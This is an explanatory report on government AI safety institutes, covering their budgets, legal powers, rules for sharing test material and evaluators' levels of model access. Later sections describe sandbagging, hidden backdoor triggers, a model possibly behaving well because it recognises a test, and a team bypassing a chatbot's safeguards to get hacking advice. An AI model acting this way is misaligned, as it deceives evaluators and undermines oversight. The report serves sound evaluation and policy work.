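# AI safety institutes and shared testing resources: how access rules work and how they affect research

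## What AI safety institutes do and what they can share

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Nine countries and the European Union now work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

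AI safety institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models they test usually belong to companies, their test questions become less useful once developers have trained models on them, and some of their findings would help criminals. Each institute therefore has to decide who may use the models, questions and findings, for what purpose and on what terms. These conditions are called access rules. Strict access rules exclude some people who might have caught mistakes.

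### Why governments created the first institutes

The first institutes grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement published by the UK government, says that governments recognised their growing role in seeing that frontier models are externally evaluated before and after release. They also planned to share the outcomes with other countries where a model would be used, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". A UK government press release described the agreement as a move away from leaving companies to judge safety by themselves.

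The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, explains the reasoning at more length. Few private organisations were testing the most advanced systems. Most testing happened inside the companies that had built them, with no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also required very sensitive knowledge, which the government argued only states could contribute.

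These reasons conflict. Outside verification requires publishing a test's methods and results, while a state's knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks has to stay secret. The founders did not resolve this conflict, and perhaps could not have. A year after the summit, the AI Security Institute wrote that there had been "no playbook" for what such a body should be.

### Regulators, standards bodies and university laboratories

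Unlike a regulator, the British institute cannot order a company to do something. The UK government wrote that the institute would not be a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the early American and Japanese institutes also lacked regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office regulates AI across the EU market and also has a safety unit that does an institute's work. An institute without legal power has to negotiate with companies for access to the models it wants to test. Araujo and colleagues think that belonging to a government has probably helped in these negotiations, because a company that refuses may face compulsory rules later.

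Safety institutes are harder to distinguish from standards bodies. A standards body writes procedures for others to follow, while an institute mainly produces evidence about particular systems. But the American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST has drafted its own guidance on running automated tests of language models. Araujo and colleagues cite some analysts who consider the institutes partly redundant because of this overlap.

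University researchers normally choose their own questions and publish what they find. Institutes tie their research more closely to decisions that governments and companies have to make, and they can draw on sensitive information from other agencies. Institutes were also meant to get access to models that academics could not. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that universities and civil society were too often unable to take part in developing advanced AI, and promised that its institute would help involve them.

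### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. Third-party evaluators test models they did not develop. They include the institutes and a number of companies and non-profit groups. The Network wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for these testers. A test of how well a new model answers graduate-level science questions is a harmless example that is enough to show the steps of an evaluation.

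The evaluator first writes down the test's purpose and exactly what it is meant to measure. This limits what anyone may claim from the results. For example, a high score on written science questions is not evidence that a model can guide somebody through laboratory work, so an evaluator worried about that should choose a different test.

Evaluators also need access to the model. Anyone can pay to send prompts to a public model, but testing an unreleased one requires the developer's cooperation. The UK government acknowledged at the outset that its institute's work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", which leading companies had pledged to give to the institute's predecessor. Evaluators must also establish which version they are testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns in *Safety first?* that small changes to a product built on a model can change its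 behaviour unpredictably and may override safety features. The same model can also perform differently depending on which company hosts it, so the Network advises evaluators to record the provider, the settings and whether the safeguards were on.

When choosing tasks, most evaluators look first at existing benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Evaluators inspect the questions by hand where possible and ask whether they are too easy to distinguish strong models from one another. They also consider whether the questions may have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination.

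A model's first answers can badly understate its ability because the instructions were ambiguous or the settings allowed too little reasoning. Elicitation is the work of adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that the test shows what the model can do. But if the evaluator keeps adjusting the prompt until the model does well on the questions used for the final score, that score will overstate its ability. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets. As a rule of thumb, two to five questions go to first experiments, 70–80% to tuning and 20–30% to the final score. An evaluator with 500 questions might explore with 5, tune with 395, and hold back the other 100 until the settings are final.

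A program can score multiple-choice answers by itself. Longer answers need a rubric, a list of criteria for each level of quality. A second language model often applies the rubric, and the Network tells evaluators to compare a sample of these automated scores with human scores.

Suppose that the model answers 83 of the last 100 questions correctly. The Canadian institute uses this figure in the Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* and gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The interval shows how far the score might move if the evaluator had drawn 100 different but similar questions. Its limits match a standard formula, the Wilson score interval:

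(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers (0.83), n is the number of questions (100) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A rival model with 87 correct answers would have an interval of about 79% to 92%. The two intervals overlap too much to justify ranking one model above the other on this test. Quadrupling the number of questions would roughly halve the width of each interval, but somebody would have to write the extra questions and, if secrecy matters, keep them secret.

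The evaluator reads transcripts of the model's answers before trusting the score, because the model may have found the answers online, refused questions it could have answered, or lost marks over formatting. It may also behave differently if something in the prompt suggests a test. A result far from the developer's published score is worth investigating, since the host may be running a degraded version of the model.

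The report then sets out the purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any ties between the evaluator and the developer. The evaluator also has to decide how much of this to publish. Withholding science questions mostly protects the test, but questions about nerve agents carry the more serious risk that publishing them could help someone cause harm.

### Five things that can be shared

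An evaluator who wants to repeat or extend this work needs some combination of model access, testing software, test questions, results and methods. Different people hold these, and the damage from a leak depends on what leaks.

**Access to models** is normally up to the developer and ranges from permission to send prompts to possession of the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour. If a tester's login to an unreleased model leaks, outsiders can use the model before its safeguards are ready, but the developer can cancel the login, whereas nobody can recall leaked weights. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which leaves no access to protect.

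**Testing software** sends the prompts, handles errors and records the answers. Britain's AI Security Institute built a package called Inspect for this purpose and made it open source in 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. A leak of such general software would do little harm. The Network encourages evaluators to use common packages, because home-made code introduces errors and shared code makes results easier to replicate. Attack scripts or hazardous tasks that a tester loads into the package need separate protection.

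**Test questions** initially belong to whoever wrote them, which may be a university group, a company or an institute. Publishing them can make them less reliable as a measure, because later models may be trained on them. Some sets are also dangerous, since an effective test of knowledge about weapons may need questions with detailed correct answers. The Government of Canada advises evaluators to withhold the contents of such a set and describe how they built and validated it, perhaps with invented examples.

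**Results** start with the evaluator and often go to the developer before anyone else. A headline score rarely helps an attacker, but a transcript that shows how a tester got past a model's safeguards does, at least until the developer repairs the weakness. Results can also expose trade secrets. techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported that the UK institute would publish selected results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. Such a policy can tighten quickly. In November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, said that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why.

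**Methods** include the test design, the prompts that drew out a model's best performance and the techniques that defeated its safeguards. The staff who ran the test hold much of this knowledge. General advice, such as the Network's guidance, is safe to publish. Detailed methods can help a developer tune a model to the test or give an attacker instructions, and techUK reported that the UK institute would keep the details of its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether a surprising result comes from the model or from a flaw in the test.

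In practice the five are hard to separate. A full evaluation log contains the questions, the prompts and the model's answers, so an institute that releases complete logs has released most of its test and much of its method along with the results.

### Access rules and contributions to research

Most of the arrangements that institutes use are versions of three basic access rules. A resource may be open to all, so that anyone can obtain it without asking, although a licence may limit what they do with it. It may be open to vetted users, in which case the holder checks who is asking and why, and sets terms. Or it may be internal only, in which case the holder shares nothing except any findings it passes to the developer of the tested model.

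The rules can differ between parts of an evaluation. An institute might run open software on an unreleased model that only vetted testers may use, keep the questions internal and publish the score. For reporting, the Canadian institute similarly recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and for developers, who may need to know exactly how a safeguard failed. Its default is as much openness as safety allows. A few months earlier, the Network's members had listed the question of what evaluators should share as unresolved in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

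Institutes have reason for some caution, because they can release withheld material later but cannot withdraw a question set that thousands of people have downloaded. Withholding material also does harm, mostly to people who never see it and so cannot say what they would have done with it.

In this report, contributing to research means adding tasks, code, data, replications or findings. Control, meaning the power to decide what an institute tests, is separate. A graduate student who writes a new benchmark for Inspect has contributed even if no institute ever runs it, while an official who picks the next model for testing has exercised control without contributing. A rule can therefore let more people contribute without changing who decides what is tested.

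A student who wants to add a science benchmark needs open software and a public model to try it on. Replicating an institute's finding about an unreleased model would require that version of the model, the original questions and the settings behind the reported score. An exact replication is impossible if any of these is internal only.

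## How the national institutes differ in mandate, money and legal power

The ten members of the Network differ in how they work and what legal powers they have. The British institute employs a large team that attacks models to find their weaknesses. The Canadian institute pays outside experts for much of its research. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. These differences affect what test material each body has available to share. An institute that runs few tests of its own has few secret questions or unpublished results, so it can offer little to a researcher who wants to check them.

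### The ten members compared

Little public information is available for about half of the members, and "unknown" in the table does not mean "no". The EU and Singapore budgets are one-off setup sums that Araujo and colleagues listed in 2024, so they cannot be compared with the yearly figures for Britain and the United States.

| Member | Host | Founded | Current name | Staff | Budget | Tests models itself | Can compel access | Funds outside researchers |
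|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | 2026 | AI Safety Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Testing is a stated task | Unknown | Unknown |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Unknown | C$50m over five years | Yes, including joint tests | No known power | Yes |
| EU | European Commission | 2024 | AI Office | Unknown | €46.5m for setup | Has the power to | Yes, since August 2026 | Unknown |
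| France | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security | 2025 | INESIA | Unknown | Unknown | Evaluation is a stated task | Unknown | Unknown |
| Japan | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Planned in 2024 to rely on partners' tests | No | Unknown |
| Kenya | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
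| Singapore | Infocomm Media Development Authority | 2022, given its safety role in 2024 | Digital Trust Centre | Unknown | $37m for setup | Yes, in joint tests | Unknown | Unknown |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK | Cabinet Office | 2023 | AI Security Institute | Roughly 100 or more | £66m a year | Yes | No | Yes |
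| US | Department of Commerce, through NIST | 2023 | CAISSI | Less than a third of the UK's | $10m a year, plus a loan | Yes | No | Unknown |

Several governments did not build a testing laboratory from scratch. Singapore made an existing research centre its institute. Japan placed its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency and announced that the institute would do no research and development of its own. Araujo and colleagues therefore expected the Japanese institute to reuse evaluations from other institutes. They thought the EU and Canada might do the same, given the resources, staff and access to leading companies that each had at the time.

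France gave innovation more weight than the first institutes had. It had an AI Evaluation Center in 2024 and created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating and securing AI, in 2025. Australia helped to found the Network in 2024 but opened its own institute only in 2026. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* lists the Australian institute's tasks as monitoring, testing and sharing information on new capabilities, risks and harms. The institute will also exchange staff with its British counterpart, a low-cost way for a newcomer to acquire unwritten know-how.

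China and India are outside the Network. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues found a Chinese AI Safety Network with an English-language website, no Chinese one and few visible links to the government. They could not tell whether the site's projects came from that network or were work its members would have done anyway. In India, public discussion centred on what AI could do for health, education and farming, although the people involved accepted that safety mattered. By May 2026 a New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express, counted both countries among those that had formed institutes similar to Britain's.

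### The United Kingdom: a large testing team without legal powers

When the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its testing programme changed little. In 2024 the institute was already testing whether models could help with cyberattacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, could act without supervision, or had weak safeguards. Two years later, The New York Times described much the same list, with the addition of manipulating human behaviour.

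The institute stands out for how much of this work its own employees do. They come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. One team recently needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. The team reports such weaknesses to the company, which tries to fix them and tells the team what it changed. The New York Times put the total staff at roughly 100, but the AI Security Institute claims more than 100 technical staff alone, so the total is probably higher. Employees below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year, and some turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

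Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could give the institute the power to demand a model. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models.

The UK institute's influence is clearer inside government. Its chief technology officer has also advised the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In July 2026 the government broke up the science and technology department that had housed the institute. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* set out the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

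The British institute gives its budget as £66 million per financial year. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, that is about $88 million, or nearly nine times the American center's yearly appropriation of about $10 million. The Times gave the American figure in the same sentence as £360 million, or about $480 million, for the British institute. The £360 million is the government's total backing, not one year's budget, so dividing one figure by the other wrongly suggests that the British institute is 48 times richer.

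Mint's *AI oversight*, a newspaper column from September 2026, gives another figure of £240 million, granted in 2025, which would last about three and a half years at the current rate of spending. A month after the column appeared, the government announced another £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times. It would be wrong to add the new money to the £66 million without knowing how many years it has to cover.

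### The United States: standards and national security testing

In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it later became CAISSI. The Canadian institute also abbreviates its name to CAISI, so the abbreviation alone may refer to either body.

Officials said the 2025 name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wanted the center to concentrate on standards because that is what NIST is good at. Yet Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the bill, said the old and new bodies shared many functions. The center kept testing models, and its published comparison of the Chinese DeepSeek model with leading American ones considered the effects on national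 security.

Standards work and security testing suit different access rules. A standard is useful only if everyone who has to follow it can read it, whereas an assessment of how well a model can attack computer networks may stay classified. NIST has long experience with standards, but in June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that gave much of the security testing to other agencies. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA are in charge of designing a voluntary review of new models and a classified test of their cyber abilities. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

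The center's regular budget was $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. The British institute has almost six times the larger figure, and Transformer reports that it has more than three times the center's staff.

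In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the center into law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the work will need closer to $100 million and proposed that sum in committee, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would require.

The center's lack of legal power may be a bigger problem than money. No federal agency or AI company has a legal duty to act on its findings, and Congress has never defined the center's responsibilities in law. Transformer describes the consequences in 2026. In April the White House removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. When officials restricted two of Anthropic's models, the center seems to have tested one of them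 days beforehand, but its findings apparently had little effect on the decision. The Associated Press reported that by November the center's staff were answering to the White House.

Transformer also notes that documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about their recent models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the center. This suggests that the center found fewer, but a company may leave out findings that an agency wants to keep secret, and the center was by then unable to publish its own account.

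### The European Union: a regulator that can demand access

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and gets its authority from the EU AI Act. The Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

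The Commission can start by demanding documents from a company. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is obeying the law, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a danger from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. An independent scientific panel can prompt an investigation by sending the office an alert.

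To evaluate a model, the Commission may request access through the software interface that customers use or by other technical means, including the source code. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

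A company that refuses access, ignores a request for documents or breaks its other duties under the Act may have to pay a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

No other member has a confirmed power like this, but the right to evaluate a model is of little use without people who can do it well. Araujo and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the EU would be at the forefront of testing. The office can appoint experts with skills it lacks, which may help. The law is also a less certain way to get access to unreleased models than a good relationship with the developer, because most duties in the Act depend on a company placing its model on the European market.

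### Canada: grants alongside government projects

Canada set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years, an average of C$10 million a year. It studies risks including impersonation and fraud with AI-generated content, and systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. An office in the industry ministry handles policy and international work, while most of the research happens elsewhere.

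Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister, describes two routes for this research. In the first, the government pays the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation that funds scientists in Canada and abroad, to run grant programmes. CIFAR announced ten small, high-risk projects in June 2025, on subjects such as misinformation and models that reflect human values. In November 2025 it launched two longer collaborations, one on AI-generated material in the justice system and the other on models that treat speakers of minority dialects unfairly.

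On the second route, the government chooses the subjects and its own research body, the National Research Council, carries out the projects with partners. The council had begun 13 projects by the time of the briefing, covering deepfake detection, robot safety, the risks of AI systems that act on their own, and new benchmarks. The institute also takes part in joint testing exercises and has an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI developer.

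The Canadian design makes it easier for outsiders to contribute to research. A university group with a grant can choose its own approach and does not need a security clearance to study dialect bias. The same group would find it much harder to study how an unreleased model answers questions about weapons, because a grant does not include access to the model. Canada has in effect funded a wide range of research, while Britain has funded deeper work on a few severe risks. In July 2025 the two countries also signed a C$1 million partnership to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

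Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the British institute should not go far toward Canada's approach of funding research, because its technical staff are its most important asset and becoming a research funder would overstretch them. Canada avoids much of that burden by leaving the grants to CIFAR.

### What remains of the first wave

In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three had taken shape under the influence of the Bletchley summit. They were technical bodies inside government with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. Their work centred on evaluations, which supported three broader functions: research, standards, and cooperation with companies and other governments. Araujo and colleagues also attributed the institutes' speed to their small size and their distance from ordinary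 bureaucracy.

Even then, some of the similarities existed only in plans. Only the British institute had published significant work on specific evaluations. The American institute had the most detailed plans, while Japan expected to rely on its partners.

Two years later, the British and American bodies are still technical, evaluations remain central to both, and neither has gained regulatory powers. Transformer reports that the American center is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The safety mandate has weakened, at least on paper, as both governments removed "safety" from the bodies' names in 2025. In Britain, the change mostly narrowed the emphasis to security risks. In the United States, it came with a new official purpose, although much of the daily work continued.

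The institutes have lost almost all their distance from politics. The American center has lost its leader and its freedom to publish since 2024, even though it never had power over any company. Araujo and colleagues thought that staying out of regulation had spared the institutes political trouble, which was a reasonable reading in 2024. The British institute has also moved closer to the prime minister, and so far this seems to have brought it influence and money. A change of prime minister or priorities could presumably reverse that.

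### Voluntary cooperation and dependence on developers

People who favour voluntary arrangements argue that companies are more open with a tester that cannot punish them. A company that shares a model early, explains its safeguards and asks for help fixing them also provides evidence that a regulator could use against it. The British institute's record fits this argument. It has found serious gaps in every leading model it has tested, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Xander Davies, who leads one of its teams, told the New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

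This record shows that companies will cooperate with voluntary testing, but not that they would have cooperated less with a regulator, because no member of the Network was known to have powers like a regulator's until August 2026. The AI Office's first evaluations will be better evidence, particularly if companies send it only what the law requires.

Companies may also have cooperated partly to avoid compulsory rules, which would make their cooperation less voluntary than it looked. A government that promises never to introduce such rules gives up this leverage. The American order of June 2026 comes close to such a promise. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that none of the order's provisions may be read as permission for mandatory licensing or approval before release. On the day the order was published, OpenAI called for compulsory testing by the center.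 The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models for review* presents this proposal as a mixture of real concern and self-interest, because large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones.

The case against relying on goodwill became much stronger in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was confident that testing would continue, but he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

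A legal power might not have solved the problem, because the request came from the companies' own government. If a British law had required access, the companies would have had to break it, defy the White House or delay their release in Britain. The EU could face the same difficulty, although a delay in its larger market would cost the companies more. Legal power probably helps an institute more when a company is reluctant than when a foreign government opposes access.

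Depending on developers for access could also affect an institute's judgement, since an institute that needs to test a developer's next model has a reason not to embarrass the company over the current one. Critics cited by Araujo and colleagues worried that close relations with industry might compromise impartiality. Personal interests matter as well. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding, but outsiders would struggle to find any because it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

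A draft American bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor licensed by the center, which would move out of NIST but stay in the Commerce Department. The center would then have authority over the auditors and would no longer depend on each company's permission for every check. Companies could still ignore the auditors' recommendations.

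## How evaluators get access to AI models

Regulators that demand access to a model and institutes that request it both have to settle what that access includes. An evaluator may see the finished product or an unreleased version, with its safeguards on or off, for a few days or several weeks. These terms determine how much confidence a reassuring result justifies. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account may find no dangerous abilities only because the product's filters hid them.

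### Five routes to a model

Developers control four of the five main routes.

| Route | Who decides | What the evaluator gets | How long | Developer's say over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Developer, through its terms of use | The released product with its safeguards on | As long as the developer offers that version | No advance review, but it can close the account |
| Researcher access programme | Developer, after an application | Free or cheaper use, sometimes with extra features | Set by the programme | Depends on the programme's terms |
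| Voluntary pre-deployment agreement | Developer, sometimes under pressure from its government | An unreleased version, sometimes without safeguards | Often about a week | Depends on the agreement |
| Legal demand | The EU's AI Office | The model's interface or deeper technical access | Set by the office | No general veto, though the law protects trade secrets |
| Evaluators inside the company | Developer | Negotiable, and could include internal documents and unfinished models | Negotiable | Depends on the agreement |

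The public interface gives researchers the most freedom, because they need no special agreement and can publish without showing the developer a draft. But it is a poor way to measure danger. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a product's safeguards can hide the underlying model's capabilities. Limits on the number of requests may also leave the evaluator with too few answers for a statistically sound result. Because the model is already on sale, any warning comes too late to affect its release.

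A researcher access programme lowers the cost of this work, but the developer chooses who takes part. Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that such programmes could not replace independent access because they had too little money, represented too narrow a group of researchers and depended too much on the companies' interests.

The British institute gets access to models mainly through pre-deployment agreements. These allow a developer to fix problems before a model reaches customers, but they leave little time for testing. Charnock and colleagues report that the institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders often cannot tell which models an institute has received. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic,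 xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google DeepMind. The minister replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Evaluators who work inside a company could study a model during training, before it is finished. This matters more if the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) is right that risks now emerge during development. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These evaluators may see much more than an institute with a temporary login, but they also rely more on their host. Their independence will depend largely on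 who pays them, whether the company can remove them and whether it can stop them from publishing.

### Model access, information and time

Developers and evaluators often use "access" loosely, so Charnock and colleagues divide it into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has.

Evaluators can have black-box, grey-box or white-box access to the model itself. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. It can also include fine-tuning (training the model further on the evaluator's own examples). White-box access opens all the internals, so the evaluator can read and change the model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a prompt)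 and retrain the model towards any goal.

The information covers the training data, the settings of the released product, the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. A developer can reveal a little or a lot about each. For example, a company with worrying internal test results could share full reports and transcripts, describe only its methods and sample sizes, or answer a yes-or-no question about the results. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, this last kind of answer, stating that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The statement was more useful than no answer, but METR could not check it.

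The time evaluators have affects how useful the other two parts are. Evaluators with less than three weeks can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they struggle to design new tests or repeat failed ones. An evaluator with only five days may not finish reading a large set of internal reports. A longer test takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release, and the model may change so much during testing that the results no longer apply to the version on sale.

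Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels. Each level includes everything in the levels before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching term in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outputs, written reasoning, versions from different stages of training, versions without training to refuse, filters on or off | Hidden instructions, broad subjects in the training data, details of safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
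| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Settings for tools and data, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, retraining towards any goal, direct access to filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds, rules for staff access | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

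Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than a customer account does. A customer cannot switch off the filters or ask for a version of the model that was not trained to refuse requests. A developer who describes a test as "black-box" therefore leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it.

The definitions of these levels are not settled either. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopted the three levels four months later but defined them differently. They put the model's raw reasoning and its hidden instructions in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. A company that promised "AL1 access" could therefore withhold both and still meet the 2026 paper's definition, but not Charnock and colleagues'.

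### What each level can detect or miss

If a model correctly answers 31 of 100 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, each with four options, its score is compatible with guessing. Guessing would give about 25 correct answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's score runs from roughly 23% to 41%. The evaluator then has to find out whether the model lacks the knowledge or the knowledge is hidden.

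An evaluator who has access only to the public product can learn little about what the model knows. Filters may block some questions and the model may refuse others, and in either case the evaluator cannot tell whether the model knows the answer.

At AL1, the evaluator turns off the filters and repeats the test on a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse. If the score jumps to 80, the safeguards were hiding the knowledge. If it stays at 31, the evaluator can read the model's written reasoning to see whether it tried and failed or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. But a sandbagging model might not write down that it is doing so.

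At AL2, the evaluator could fine-tune the model on a few hundred similar questions and then repeat the original test. A large improvement would suggest that the model already had the knowledge, as long as the training questions did not reveal the test answers. An attacker who can fine-tune the released model could produce the same improvement, so the result is also evidence of how much harm the model could do in practice.

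Word probabilities help with rare behaviour. Suppose that the model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, because 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that answer directly:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the answer's first word or word fragment, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The evaluator can calculate the figure of 1 in 10,000 with one pass through the model, but has to know which answer to look for and repeat the calculation for each different wording of it.

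At AL3 the evaluator can look for signs of sandbagging in the model's activations, often with a probe, a small program trained to recognise patterns such as those that accompany a false statement. White-box access also helps evaluators find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. If an obscure phrase unlocks the biology answers, an evaluator who can only send prompts would have to find it by chance. Charnock and colleagues note that even the complete training data would not make up for a lack of white-box access.

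When Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model rarely behaved deceptively, but Apollo was concerned that it might have recognised the test and behaved well for that reason. Reading more answers of the same kind would not have settled the question. White-box methods might have helped, though nobody knows how much. The evidence for them comes from models with published weights, and as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside evaluators trying them on a closed model.

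### "Appropriate" access under the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code includes three standards for what is appropriate: "best practice", which developers already accept; "the state of the art", which goes further; and "more innovative" methods, which go further still. It does not list what an evaluator should receive under each.

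Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to these standards, but the match is their own interpretation and rests partly on an inference. The Code says that outside evaluators who monitor a model after release should get the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators probably need the same before release, since the risks and costs to the developer would be similar. A company could object that a leak before release does more damage. The inference still seems to me a reasonable reading of the Code's purpose, because an evaluator who sees a dangerous ability only after release cannot help prevent the release.

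The Code sets a 20-day minimum for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That is too short even for AL1, the level that is supposed to describe accepted practice. A company can also follow "best practice" and still not comply with the Code.

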